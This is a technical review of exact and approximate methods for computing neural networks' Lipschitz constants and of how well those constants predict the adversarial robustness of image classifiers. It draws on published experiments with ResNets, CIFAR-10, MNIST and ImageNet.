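Jordan and Dimakis's exact method, LipMIP, searches a region for the largest gradient of a ReLU network. The network has no gradient at a kink, so they use the generalised Jacobian, which is the set of all limits of Jacobians at nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For the ReLU at zero, this set contains every number from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz constant over the region is the largest norm of any matrix in the region's generalised Jacobians.

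Backpropagation can return a slope outside this set. In the first section's example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it returns 2 at zero instead of 1. To exclude such cases, Jordan and Dimakis require the network to be in general position, which means roughly that with d inputs, no more than d units can switch on or off at the same point. The example has one input but two units that switch at zero. Changing one bias slightly, as in 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x − 0.01), puts the network in general position. The function then has slope 2 between −0.01 and 0, which doubles its true Lipschitz constant, but random samples could easily miss such a short interval.

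LipMIP writes the search as a mixed-integer program, which maximises a linear function under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets a variable z for its input and a switch a for its slope. If z is known to lie between −2 and 5, the inequalities

z ≤ 5a and z ≥ −2(1 − a)

force a to be 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. At z = 0 either value is allowed. The gradient then comes from backpropagation, which multiplies by weights and by switches. Multiplying by a weight is linear, and a few more inequalities can express multiplication by a switch. The same devices express the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the gradient. The solver can discard many on/off patterns at once when it proves that none of them beats the best slope found so far. If it stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

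The search can take exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis prove that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard by relating it to the maximum independent set of a graph, the largest set of vertices with no two joined by an edge. The problems are similar because a steep slope often requires many units to be on together, and some units cannot be on at the same time. The size of a maximum independent set is hard to approximate, so the Lipschitz constant is too. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, that no algorithm solves the standard logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time.

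### Faster upper bounds

Allowing the switches to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the mixed-integer program into a linear program, which is much faster to solve. Jordan and Dimakis call this version LipLP. Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.1)

on the interval from −1 to 1. Its slope is the sum of its two switches, and since the two units are never on together, the Lipschitz constant is 1. At x = 0, however, the linear program can set the first switch to 1 and the second to 0.91, so its upper bound is 1.91.

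Bound propagation is faster still. Like the local bounds of Huang and colleagues, it starts with an interval for each unit's input. Units that are always on have slope 1, those that are always off have slope 0, and the rest are allowed any slope in between. A second pass, from the output back to the input, combines these slopes with the weights to bound each entry of the gradient. In the example, both units can be on or off, and the bound is 2. On the smaller interval from 0.5 to 1, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the bound is exactly 1. FastLip is one such method, and LipMIP uses it to find the limits on z.

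LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the fact that a ReLU's output moves in the same direction as its input and never further. In the two-unit network from the first section, suppose that the inputs change by d and e and the hidden units' outputs by r and s. The first unit's input changes by 3d, so r(3d − r) ≥ 0, and the second unit's changes by e, so s(e − s) ≥ 0. The logits change by r and 3s. Some algebra gives

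9(d² + e²) − (r² + 9s²) = (3d − r)² + 9(e − s)² + 2·r(3d − r) + 18·s(e − s).

No term on the right can be negative, so the logits change by at most 3 times as much as the inputs. This proves an upper bound of 3, which is the true Lipschitz constant, whereas the product of the norms gave 9.

The numbers 2 and 18 are multipliers, one for each unit. LipSDP finds the multipliers that prove the smallest bound by solving a semidefinite program, in which a matrix built from the weights and multipliers must have no negative eigenvalues. A faster version uses one multiplier for a whole layer, and the smallest bound it can prove for this network is 5.

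### Errors of the competing estimates

Jordan and Dimakis compared these methods' estimates with the exact constant on two kinds of network. One had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished the MNIST digits 1 and 7. For this network, they computed the constant over ℓ∞ balls of size 0.1. The other had ten inputs and 70 hidden units and was trained on synthetic data. For that one, they computed the constant over the unit hypercube. The table gives each estimate's error relative to the exact value and the time it took on the MNIST network. SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, estimates how much of one layer's stretch the next can pass on.

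| Method | Type of result | Error, MNIST | Error, synthetic | Seconds, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope at random points | Lower bound | −42% | −33% | 0.33 |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% | 20.6 |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 0 | 69.2 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | +362% | 0.23 |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63% | +388% | 0.002 |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% | 20.6 |
| SeqLip | Estimate | +120% | +99% | 0.02 |
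| Product of norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% | Under 0.001 |

CLEVER's estimate of the Lipschitz constant was too low on one network and too high on the other, so a fixed safety factor could not correct it. On MNIST, dividing a margin by the estimate would give a radius 1.6 times as large as the exact constant allows. CLEVER was only slightly more accurate than taking the steepest slope at random points, but took about 60 times as long.

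The ranking of the upper bounds depends on the region. LipLP and FastLip use local information, so they did well on the small MNIST balls and badly on the whole hypercube, where many more units are undecided. LipSDP bounds the global ℓ2 constant, so comparing it with a local constant in another norm puts it at a disadvantage. Even the worst bound in the table was only 11 times too large, but these networks have just three hidden layers.

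Jordan and Dimakis also used LipMIP to track the exact Lipschitz constant of one small architecture as it trained on synthetic data. The constant rose under every training method they tried. It was larger with a penalty on the squared weights than with no regularisation, and adversarial training with the one-step fast gradient sign method kept it lowest. This gives some support to Liang and Huang's suggestion that restricting the weights can make a network less smooth, although the experiment used a single dataset and a network far smaller than theirs. In a separate experiment, the absolute errors of the estimates also grew during training, so an estimator that looks accurate on an untrained network may become less accurate as the network trains.

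### Certified local bounds and attack failures

LipSDP becomes slow for deep networks because it solves one large problem covering all the layers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits this into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so computation time grows in proportion to depth. It also makes the bound local to a ball of inputs. Before solving a layer's problem, it already has a Lipschitz bound for the map from the input to each of the layer's units. Multiplying that bound by the ball's radius gives an interval for the unit's value, which may narrow the range of slopes its activation can have. Narrower ranges lead to a smaller bound for the next layer. Of the method's three versions, the most accurate solves for one multiplier per unit, the second solves for one per layer, and the fastest uses a formula instead of a solver.

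Such bounds show that the product of the norms can far exceed the Lipschitz constant of a network with random weights. For 20 layers of 40 units, the product was 5,187, while LipSDP gave an upper bound of 3.19. For 60 layers of 100 units, the product was 4.9 × 10¹², while applying LipSDP to ten-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds gave 5,743. The product therefore overestimated the Lipschitz constant by a factor of at least 1,600 for the smaller network and at least 850 million for the larger one.

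Xu and Sivaranjani also shrank the ball around one input point of a 30-layer random network with five input dimensions. Automatic differentiation gave a gradient norm of 0.0015 at that point, while the product bound was 3.1 × 10¹⁰.

| Radius | Most accurate version | Fastest version |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 9.4 × 10⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| 1/5 | 8.5 × 10⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 6.0 × 10⁶ |
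| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 6.0 × 10⁵ |

At a radius of 1/3125, the upper bound equals the gradient at the centre, so the local constant is known. At 1/25, the constant is between 0.0015 and 0.0090. At 1/5, it could be anywhere between 0.0015 and 85,000.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared their bounds with the results of attacks on two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units and at least 98% accuracy. One was trained normally and the other with a penalty on the norm of its Jacobian. They attacked both networks across the test set with 40 steps of ℓ2 PGD, at eight radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, and recorded how often the attack changed the prediction. Using the middle version of their method, they computed certified upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant at the same radii around 20 random images. At every radius, the network trained with the penalty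 had a lower average bound, and the attack changed its predictions less often.

This is weak evidence that the bound measures robustness. It comes from only two networks, and the eight radii are not independent tests, because a network that resists perturbations of one size is likely to resist those of a similar size. Training also directly penalised the Jacobian of one network, so almost any measure of slope would have ranked the two in the same order.

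The local bounds also barely depend on the image at the larger radii. For the ordinary network at radius 1/2, the bound is 78.711 at many images. At one image, it is still 78.6 at radius 1/8, then falls to 58.1 at 1/32 and 16.3 at 1/256. But a perturbation of length 1/256 is smaller than a change of one brightness step in a single pixel. For the penalised network, the local bounds still made the average certified radius 6.14 times larger than the product bound did.

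### Forty orders of magnitude on ResNet-50

None of these methods has given a useful upper bound for a full ImageNet classifier. Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore compared the two bounds available at that scale. The upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. The lower bound, an empirical Lipschitz constant, is the largest ℓ2 norm of the network's Jacobian at any training image. Each Jacobian for ImageNet has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, so for ResNet-50 they used only 200,000 of the 1.2 million images.

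The product was about 10²⁷ before training, and in the trained networks it was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope. Deep networks can easily produce such large numbers. For example, if each of the 16 residual blocks in ResNet-50 had a bound of 400, the product would be about 4 × 10⁴¹.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower number is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope in and around the region the data occupy. This is a weaker claim than saying it is close to the global constant. They also measured a vision transformer, where the lower number cannot be close to the global constant because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs are unbounded.

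Their clearest example is a toy problem with two inputs. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping normal distributions and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 points correctly. The product bound was 389.1. The steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 in a search over a million points covering the whole square. Doubling the width of the square did not change the searched value. The training points alone came within 6% of it because some of them were close to the border between the classes, near which the slopes were steepest.

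Such a dense search is impossible for image classifiers, so there Khromov and Singh searched between and around the images.

They first took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes in a ResNet-18 and averaged them in pairs. The slopes at these averaged images were generally steeper than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. This test used a shallower network than the one with the gap of 40 orders of magnitude. The average of two photographs also lies on the line between them, and an attacker would rarely move in that direction.

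The second search used adversarial examples for convolutional networks of six widths. It perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image with 1,000 steps of PGD, limiting each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. The table gives the largest Jacobian norm at the original images, the largest at the perturbed images, and the largest average slope between an image and its perturbed version.

| Width | At original images | At perturbed images | Between the two |
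|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 | 118 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 | 507 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 | 601 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 | 141 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 | 103 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 | 87 |

Perturbing the images raised the largest slope by at most 4.5% and lowered it in three of the six networks. Larger perturbations gave similar results. However, PGD increases the loss rather than the slope, so it may cross a steep region and stop in a flatter one. A more direct test would be to perturb the images to increase the Jacobian's norm.

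These figures also compare only the maximum slope over the whole dataset. If the slope is 100 at one image, and searching around a second image raises the largest slope found there from 1 to 90, the maximum stays at 100 even though the second image's local constant is at least 90 times the slope at the image itself. An image's certified radius depends on its own local constant, so a stable maximum is weak evidence of how well the slope at an image describes its surroundings.

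### How much of the gap is settled

Such a large gap is strong evidence that the product bound is useless for ResNet-50, and the proved bounds of Xu and Sivaranjani show how quickly such products become too large with depth. The gap is not evidence that the lower number is right. Even if the upper bound were reduced by 30 orders of magnitude, it would still be ten billion times the lower number.

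Comparisons with exact or tightly bounded values are more informative, and they moderately support Khromov and Singh. In the small MNIST networks of Jordan and Dimakis, the steepest sampled slope was 58% of the exact constant. In the CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues, the constant lay between the searched value of 11.0 and the upper bound of 15.8, so the search could not have underestimated it by much. But the MNIST networks had only 60 hidden units, and the CIFAR-10 network's training had kept its upper bound low, so an ordinary deep network might behave differently.

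The steepest slope found in the ResNet-18 also rises with the number of images checked. It averaged 220 over random sets of 50,000 images and 249 over sets of 200,000, and it was about 279 over the full training set. This slow growth suggests that more photographs of the same kind would not reveal far steeper slopes. A random sample of 200,000 images has about a 95% chance of including at least one from a steeper region that holds one image in 67,000, but only a 2% chance if the region holds one in ten million. An attacker can still choose an input from such a region, however rare it is among photographs.

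A slope of a few hundred therefore reasonably describes ResNet-18 at its steepest on ordinary images. It is not known whether this also holds in the balls around those images, where adversarial examples lie. Settling this for one image would require either finding a much steeper point in its ball or proving an upper bound of similar size, and the upper bounds available for such networks are far larger.

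### Double descent with width

Khromov and Singh also used the two numbers to study how smoothness changes as networks grow. In double descent, the test loss rises as a network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then falls as the network grows further. They trained convolutional networks of 16 widths on CIFAR-100, with its classes grouped into 20. The steepest slope, the average slope and the product bound all followed the same pattern, peaking when the number of parameters was about equal to the number of training images, 50,000.

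The CIFAR-10 figures in the table above follow this pattern. The steepest slope rises from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, where the network has 38,870 parameters, then falls to 106 at width 40. The law of robustness does not predict this peak, because its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls steadily as the number of parameters grows.

Khromov and Singh offer a partial explanation. They prove that the variation between networks trained from different random starts is at most a constant plus a term proportional to the squared Lipschitz constants. Small Lipschitz constants therefore limit this variation, which is one source of test error. The bound doesn't show that large Lipschitz constants imply large variation, so it doesn't explain why the slopes peak. In their experiments, the bound was also much larger than the variation itself.

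The product bound and the steepest training slope sometimes show different trends in very wide networks. For fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals, the product bound began to rise again at the largest widths, so a study using only that bound would have concluded that the widest networks were becoming less smooth. In another experiment, adding the steepest training slope to the loss as a penalty improved the test loss but hardly changed the product bound.

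A classifier with a low slope can also be useless. When Khromov and Singh shuffled a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the steepest slope first rose as the network fitted the wrong labels. Once there were more wrong labels than the network could fit, the slope fell. In the extreme case, the best a network can do with random labels is to give every image the same output, which makes its Lipschitz constant zero.

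In a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay generally lowered the steepest slope at the training images, the opposite of what Jordan and Dimakis found for regularisation. The difference may come from the network, the data or the measure, since Jordan and Dimakis computed the exact constant over a region, while this experiment sampled slopes at points. The strongest weight decay in this experiment was 0.0025, a quarter of the setting that reduced robust accuracy in Liang and Huang's four architectures, so the two sets of experiments do not overlap.

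None of the networks in the width experiments were adversarially trained, and Khromov and Singh report no robust accuracy for them. They plot the loss on attacked test images, which rises sharply with the size of the attack while the largest slope barely changes. The sevenfold drop in slope between widths 10 and 40 may have made the wider network harder to attack, but it may equally reflect smaller logits, with margins that shrank by the same factor. Wu and colleagues measured stability under attack in adversarially trained networks and found that it decreased with width.

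## Ten training runs compared by an empirical Lipschitz constant

Yang and colleagues accompanied their theorem about separated classes with experiments that measured the empirical Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy of each network. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on adversarial examples had much lower constants than an ordinary network and were much more robust. But among those networks, the constant hardly predicts which is the most robust.

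### The ratio and the search

For n test images x_i, the empirical Lipschitz constant is

(1/n) Σ_i max ‖f(x_i) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x_i − x′‖_∞,

where the maximum is over all x′ within an ℓ∞ distance ε of x_i. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the network's outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.031, or about 8/255, which is also the size of the attacks.

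Every pair includes the test image, while the local Lipschitz constant allows any two points in the ball. The ratio can therefore be smaller than the local constant, but it is still enough for a certificate because a certificate only compares an image with its perturbed versions. If the correct logit falls by a and another logit rises by b, the ℓ1 change is at least a + b. An image with margin m and a true largest ratio of K is therefore safe up to a distance of m/K, or ε if that is smaller.

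In the two-unit network from the first section, the input (2, −0.2) has a margin of 6. Moving to (2 − t, −0.2 + t), with t above 0.2, lowers the first logit by 3t and raises the second by 3(t − 0.2), so the ratio of the drop in margin to the distance t is 6 − 0.6/t. For ε = 1.1, the largest ratio is 5.45, and 6/5.45 is 1.1, the distance at which the logits tie. The local Lipschitz constant over the same ball is 6, which certifies a radius of only 1.

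Nobody can find the maximum exactly for a large network, so Yang and colleagues search for it. They take ten steps of size ε/5, each in the direction that increases the ratio, without leaving the ball. The result can be below the true maximum but never above it. In the example, the ratio is 3 wherever the second coordinate is negative and the first has changed by at least as much as the second. The gradient of the ratio is zero there, so a search that starts in this region stays at 3. Dividing the margin by 3 gives a distance of 2, almost twice the actual distance.

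The paper does not state whether f(x) consists of logits or probabilities, but the reported constants suggest logits. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in the ℓ1 norm. If f(x) were probabilities, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's constant of 425.71 would require perturbations of about 0.0047 or less, which is smaller than a single search step of 0.0062. The ordinary Restricted ImageNet network's constant of 32,228.51 would require perturbations of about 0.00006, when the step is 0.001. Logits can be rescaled without changing any prediction, so some of the difference between two networks' constants may be due to scale.

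### Results on CIFAR-10

The ten runs all trained the same 40-layer wide residual network for 120 epochs without weight decay. They were ordinary training, adversarial training, the gradient penalty of Finlay and Oberman, the local linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues, TRADES with three values of β, and robust self-training (RST) with three values of λ. RST adds the loss on adversarial examples, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary loss. The original version of RST also uses unlabelled images, but Yang and colleagues left them out to keep the comparison fair.

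The table lists the runs from lowest to highest constant, with accuracies in per cent. PGD takes 10 steps, and the multi-targeted attack takes 20 towards each wrong class.

| Training | Constant | Clean | PGD | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 46.05 |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.11 | 39.58 | 38.17 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 44.53 |
| RST, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 84.61 | 40.89 | 39.29 |
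| RST, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 83.87 | 41.75 | 40.06 |
| Adversarial | 26.23 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 42.11 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 42.22 |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 19.15 |
| Local linearity | 94.68 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 14.58 |
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that smoother networks are mostly more robust, with diminishing returns. Their blog post for the machine learning group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD ML) goes further and describes a low Lipschitz constant as just as important for robustness as training with adversarial examples.

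The networks trained with the gradient penalty and with TRADES at β = 1 have empirical Lipschitz constants that differ by less than 2%, but their robust accuracies are 21.32% and 43.66%. Their clean accuracies differ by only four points, which cannot explain the gap. Of the images that each network classifies correctly, 26% remain correct under PGD for the gradient penalty and 51% for TRADES. The gradient-penalty network may have smaller margins, or it may have steep regions that the Lipschitz estimate missed.

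These two penalties also did much worse here than in the papers that introduced them. Finlay and Oberman's best network with a gradient penalty had 41.3% robust accuracy at the same attack size, and Qin and colleagues reported 51.1% for local linearity under their strongest attack. Yang and colleagues wrote their own implementation of local linearity and did not try to get the best performance from any method. The table therefore compares ten particular networks and is a poor guide to what the methods can achieve.

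Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n networks it equals

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. Ranking the ten runs from the lowest constant and from the highest PGD accuracy gives Σd² = 52 and a correlation of 0.68. For the seven runs trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training, RST and TRADES), Σd² is 50 and the correlation is only 0.11. These correlations are calculated here from the published table, not taken from the paper, and they rest on very few points.

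The correlation of 0.68 thus comes mostly from the difference between the seven adversarially trained networks and the other three. Any measure that separates these two groups would give a similar correlation. For example, ranking the networks by clean accuracy, lowest first, would also put the ordinary network and the local linearity network at the bottom.

Changing the strength of a single method gives conflicting results. Raising β from 1 to 6 in TRADES halves the constant and adds 5 points of robust accuracy. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 in RST adds 2 points of robust accuracy but increases the constant by 15%.

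### Other datasets and the reviewer's exceptions

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on MNIST with two convolutional networks, on SVHN, and on Restricted ImageNet. The table gives the corresponding rank correlations for all five sets of ten runs, again calculated for this report, using accuracy under the multi-targeted attack.

| Networks | All ten runs | Seven adversarial runs |
|---|---|---|
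| MNIST, smaller network | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| SVHN | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.39 |

The correlation over all ten runs is positive in every case, which supports the general conclusion. The correlation over only the seven adversarial runs ranges from clearly negative to strongly positive. Ranking seven networks at random would give a correlation above 0.79 or below −0.79 about 5% of the time, so only the correlation for the larger MNIST network is distinguishable from chance.

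A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues listed two exceptions to the claimed relationship. On the smaller MNIST network, TRADES with β = 6 had the lowest constant, 2.87, but its robust accuracy of 93.68% was below that of the other six adversarial runs. Adversarial training reached 97.21% with a constant of 8.84. The TRADES network was underfitting, with only 97.50% accuracy on its training images. Its lower clean accuracy explains only part of its lower robust accuracy, because PGD also changed 4.0% of its correct predictions, compared with 2.1% for adversarial training. On the larger MNIST network, the same TRADES setting gave both the lowest constant and the highest robust accuracy.

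The other exception was TRADES with β = 1 on Restricted ImageNet. Its constant of 2,144.66 was 2.4 times that of the gradient penalty, but its robust accuracy was higher, at 79.90% against 62.14%. It was also more robust, by less than one percentage point, than two of the RST networks, whose constants were 451.57 and 355.43. This network is a counterexample to another statement in the UCSD ML post, that very high Lipschitz constants imply vulnerability. The reviewer found the evidence unpersuasive and, after reading the authors' reply, wrote that many concerns remained.

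Some of these reversals may be noise, since each figure comes from a single training run. Among the adversarial runs on Restricted ImageNet, the three most robust networks differ by at most 0.15 points in accuracy under PGD, or about 15 images, yet their constants range from 201 to 397.

The paper also contains two adversarially trained SVHN networks without dropout, apparently from separate runs. Their robust accuracies under the multi-targeted attack are nearly equal, at 49.47% and 49.22%, but their constants are 13.03 and 16.51, a difference of 27%. On CIFAR-10, six of the seven adversarial runs have constants between 20.67 and 28.01, a difference of 36%, which is only slightly larger. The correlation of 0.11 therefore cannot rule out a real relationship, and testing for one would require several runs of each method.

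### Adding dropout

The robust networks fitted their training images much better than new ones, so Yang and colleagues tried dropout, switching off 50% of units for SVHN and 20% for CIFAR-10. The table shows each Lipschitz constant and PGD accuracy (in per cent), first without dropout and then with it.

| Training | SVHN, constant | SVHN, PGD | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
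| Ordinary | 149.82 → 152.38 | 2.66 → 1.52 | 425.71 → 384.48 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 16.51 → 11.68 | 54.17 → 57.90 | 26.23 → 31.59 | 43.51 → 43.07 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 23.17 → 17.59 | 51.39 → 55.22 | 23.80 → 34.45 | 41.75 → 40.24 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 10.15 → 4.99 | 54.37 → 62.41 | 22.42 → 14.69 | 46.63 → 49.01 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 5.20 → 3.30 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 13.05 → 8.13 | 48.58 → 52.32 |

Clean accuracy rose with dropout in all ten cases. The paper says at one point that dropout lowers the constant for all methods, but the constant rose in three cases. On CIFAR-10 it rose by 20% for adversarial training and 45% for RST, and on SVHN it rose slightly for ordinary training.

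These exceptions are good evidence for a link between the constant and robustness. In all eight comparisons that use a robust training method, the constant and robust accuracy moved in opposite directions. The same pattern holds under the multi-targeted attack. Each comparison keeps the method, its strength and the architecture fixed, unlike the comparison of the ten runs. The constant may therefore be more useful for tracking changes to one training method than for ranking different methods, although these are again single runs.

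The size of the change in the constant is less informative about robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RST's constant rose by almost half, but its robust accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

Dropout also narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, which the paper presents as better generalisation. Much of the narrowing came from lower robust accuracy on the training images. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.8% on the training images and rose from 48.6% to 52.3% on the test images. For RST on CIFAR-10, the gap shrank by 10 points even though robust test accuracy fell.

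### Weaknesses of the formula

A weak search yields a lower constant, and it may do so for the same networks on which a weak attack fails. The search and the PGD attack both follow gradients for ten steps of the same size. If a network's gradients are useless, both may fail, making the network appear smooth and robust. Such errors would strengthen the correlation between the constant and measured robustness even if the two were unrelated.

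Another reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper objected that ten-step PGD cannot measure true robustness, but accepted the evaluation after reading the results of the multi-targeted attack. That attack lowered most accuracies by 1 to 5 points, and by 7.5 points for the local linearity network on CIFAR-10. However, it also follows gradients, and the search for the Lipschitz constant still used ten steps. Repeating that search seems to change the result little, since the paper's two CIFAR-10 tables give constants of 23.15 and 22.92 for what appears to be the same RST network. But the search could give consistent results and still miss the steepest slope every time.

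The average also does not show how the ratio varies between images. Suppose one network has a ratio of 10 at 99 images and 1,000 at one, while another has a ratio of 20 at all 100. Their averages are 19.9 and 20. If an attack succeeds wherever the ratio exceeds 15, the first network has 99% robust accuracy and the second has 0%. The UCSD ML post defends averaging because a network should be smooth on average even if there are outliers. That aim is reasonable, but because an average is very sensitive to outliers, the median or the share of images above a stated ratio would describe typical smoothness better.

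The ℓ1 norm makes the constant depend on the number of classes. If every logit changes by 0.5, the total change is 5 with ten classes and 500 with a thousand. This doesn't affect comparisons within a dataset, and it can't explain the high constants for Restricted ImageNet, which has only nine classes. Those constants may be high partly because the images have four times as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, so an ℓ∞ perturbation can change more values.

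Adding up the outputs also puts the measured constants on a different scale from the paper's theorem, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of each output separately. The theorem's CIFAR-10 classifier has ten scores, each with a Lipschitz constant of up to 9.4, so its measured constant could be as high as 94. That is higher than the constants of eight of the ten trained networks, even though the classifier is perfectly robust on the images used to build it.

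Finally, the ratio does not show which class gains. In the two-unit network, moving from (2, −0.2) to (1.5, 0.3) changes the logits from 6 and 0 to 4.5 and 0.9 and cuts the margin from 6 to 3.6. Moving to (2.5, 0.3) changes them to 7.5 and 0.9 and raises the margin to 6.6. Both moves give a ratio of 4.8, so the search could return either, though only the first brings the input closer to a mistake. Measuring the change in the margin, as in the certificate of Hein and Andriushchenko, would avoid this problem and the dependence on the number of classes.

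The meta-reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper noted that their way of implementing smoothness had drawn criticism, and hoped it would lead other researchers to look for alternatives.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Direct comparisons between measured Lipschitz constants and accuracy under AutoAttack are still rare. *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed, 2025) makes one using three small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. It compares ordinary training with two schedules for stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training. One of the schedules is the paper's own. To measure local constants, Nayal and colleagues applied a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1/255 and divided the change in the output by that length, without searching for a direction that changed the output more.

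| Training | Mean constant | Median | Maximum | Clean accuracy, % | AutoAttack, 8/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0111 | 0.0006 | 0.2492 | 91.00 | 28.5 |
| Linear schedule | 0.0153 | 0.0010 | 0.2766 | 89.27 | 24.1 |
| Their schedule | 0.0119 | 0.0007 | 0.2601 | 90.88 | 31.1 |

The most robust network had a slightly higher Lipschitz constant than the ordinary one by all three measures. The ordinary network's mean was more than 18 times its median, so a few steep cases largely determined the mean.

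This is weak evidence against a relationship, because there are only three networks and a single perturbation will usually miss the steepest direction. The attack results are also surprising. The ordinary network kept 28.5% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 without adversarial training, whereas the ordinary networks of Yang and colleagues and of Liang and Huang had almost none at that size.

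The theory behind the schedule also contains an error. If a layer has Lipschitz constant 3 and training skips it 10% of the time, its average factor is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The formula that Nayal and colleagues use gives 1.2, because it swaps the two probabilities. Their bound on the network's constant therefore rises as training skips more layers, the opposite of what they intended. They acknowledge that it is still an open question whether they have bounded the global Lipschitz constant.

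Other recent papers use even cruder estimates or compare bounds. In their 2026 paper on Fisher information, Zhang and colleagues take the gradient at the data point as the Lipschitz constant, which does not account for steep slopes nearby. Xu and Sivaranjani compared two networks using certified bounds and PGD.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) also compares two fully connected networks, each about 45% accurate on CIFAR-10. The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is 15.2 for one and 7,618.8 for the other. Over 2,000 test images, ℓ2 attacks needed larger perturbations to fool the network with the smaller bound. The comparison is fairer than most because the networks have similar clean accuracy. But their true Lipschitz constants may differ by much less than the bounds, and two networks are too few to establish how robustness varies with the constant in general.

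Compressing a network may sometimes make it smoother but less robust. In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied adversarially trained networks after pruning, which sets most of the weights to zero. They argue that moderate pruning can help because it lowers an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, but that very heavy pruning makes networks much less robust. They attribute this loss of robustness to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

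The condition number alone cannot measure robustness, because it stays the same when a matrix is multiplied by 1,000. But it can reveal that a matrix shrinks some inputs much more than some perturbations, which the Lipschitz constant misses. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0.001) has a spectral norm of 1 and a condition number of 1,000. It maps the input (0, 1) to (0, 0.001) and leaves the perturbation (0.01, 0) unchanged. The perturbation is a hundredth of the input's length before the mapping and ten times its length afterward. Feng and colleagues base their argument on weight norms rather than measured constants, so it does not establish that this happens in their pruned networks.

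*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks that are easy to compress have a few dominant units or singular values, which raise the Lipschitz constant and give attackers sensitive directions to exploit. In the paper's experiments, such networks were more vulnerable to attack, even after adversarial training. On MNIST, the paper reports the mean and maximum measured ratio of output change to input change. It treats the mean as a lower bound on the expected local constant and the maximum as a lower bound on the global constant.

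The two papers disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Barsbey and colleagues compare matrices with the same total squared weight. Concentrating the weight of diag(1, 1) in one direction gives diag(1.41, 0), which raises the spectral norm from 1 to 1.41. Pruning the same matrix gives diag(1, 0), which leaves the norm at 1. Whether compression raises or lowers a network's Lipschitz constant therefore depends on how much the remaining weights grow.

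## Rescaled outputs and the role of the margin

Every Lipschitz constant in these comparisons depends on the scale of the network's logits, which doesn't affect its robustness. Multiplying all the logits by ten makes the constant ten times larger, because the same change in the input now changes the output ten times as much. But the highest logit stays the highest at every input, so the network makes the same predictions and the same perturbations fool it.

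Suppose a network's margin is 2 at some image and has a Lipschitz constant of 10. The certified radius is then 2/10 = 0.2. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by ten raises the margin to 20 and the constant to 100, so the certified radius is still 0.2. The original network would seem ten times smoother if we compared only the constants.

Yang and colleagues published Lipschitz constants without margins, so we can't tell from their table how much of the 33-fold difference between ordinary training and the strongest TRADES setting is due to the scale of the outputs.

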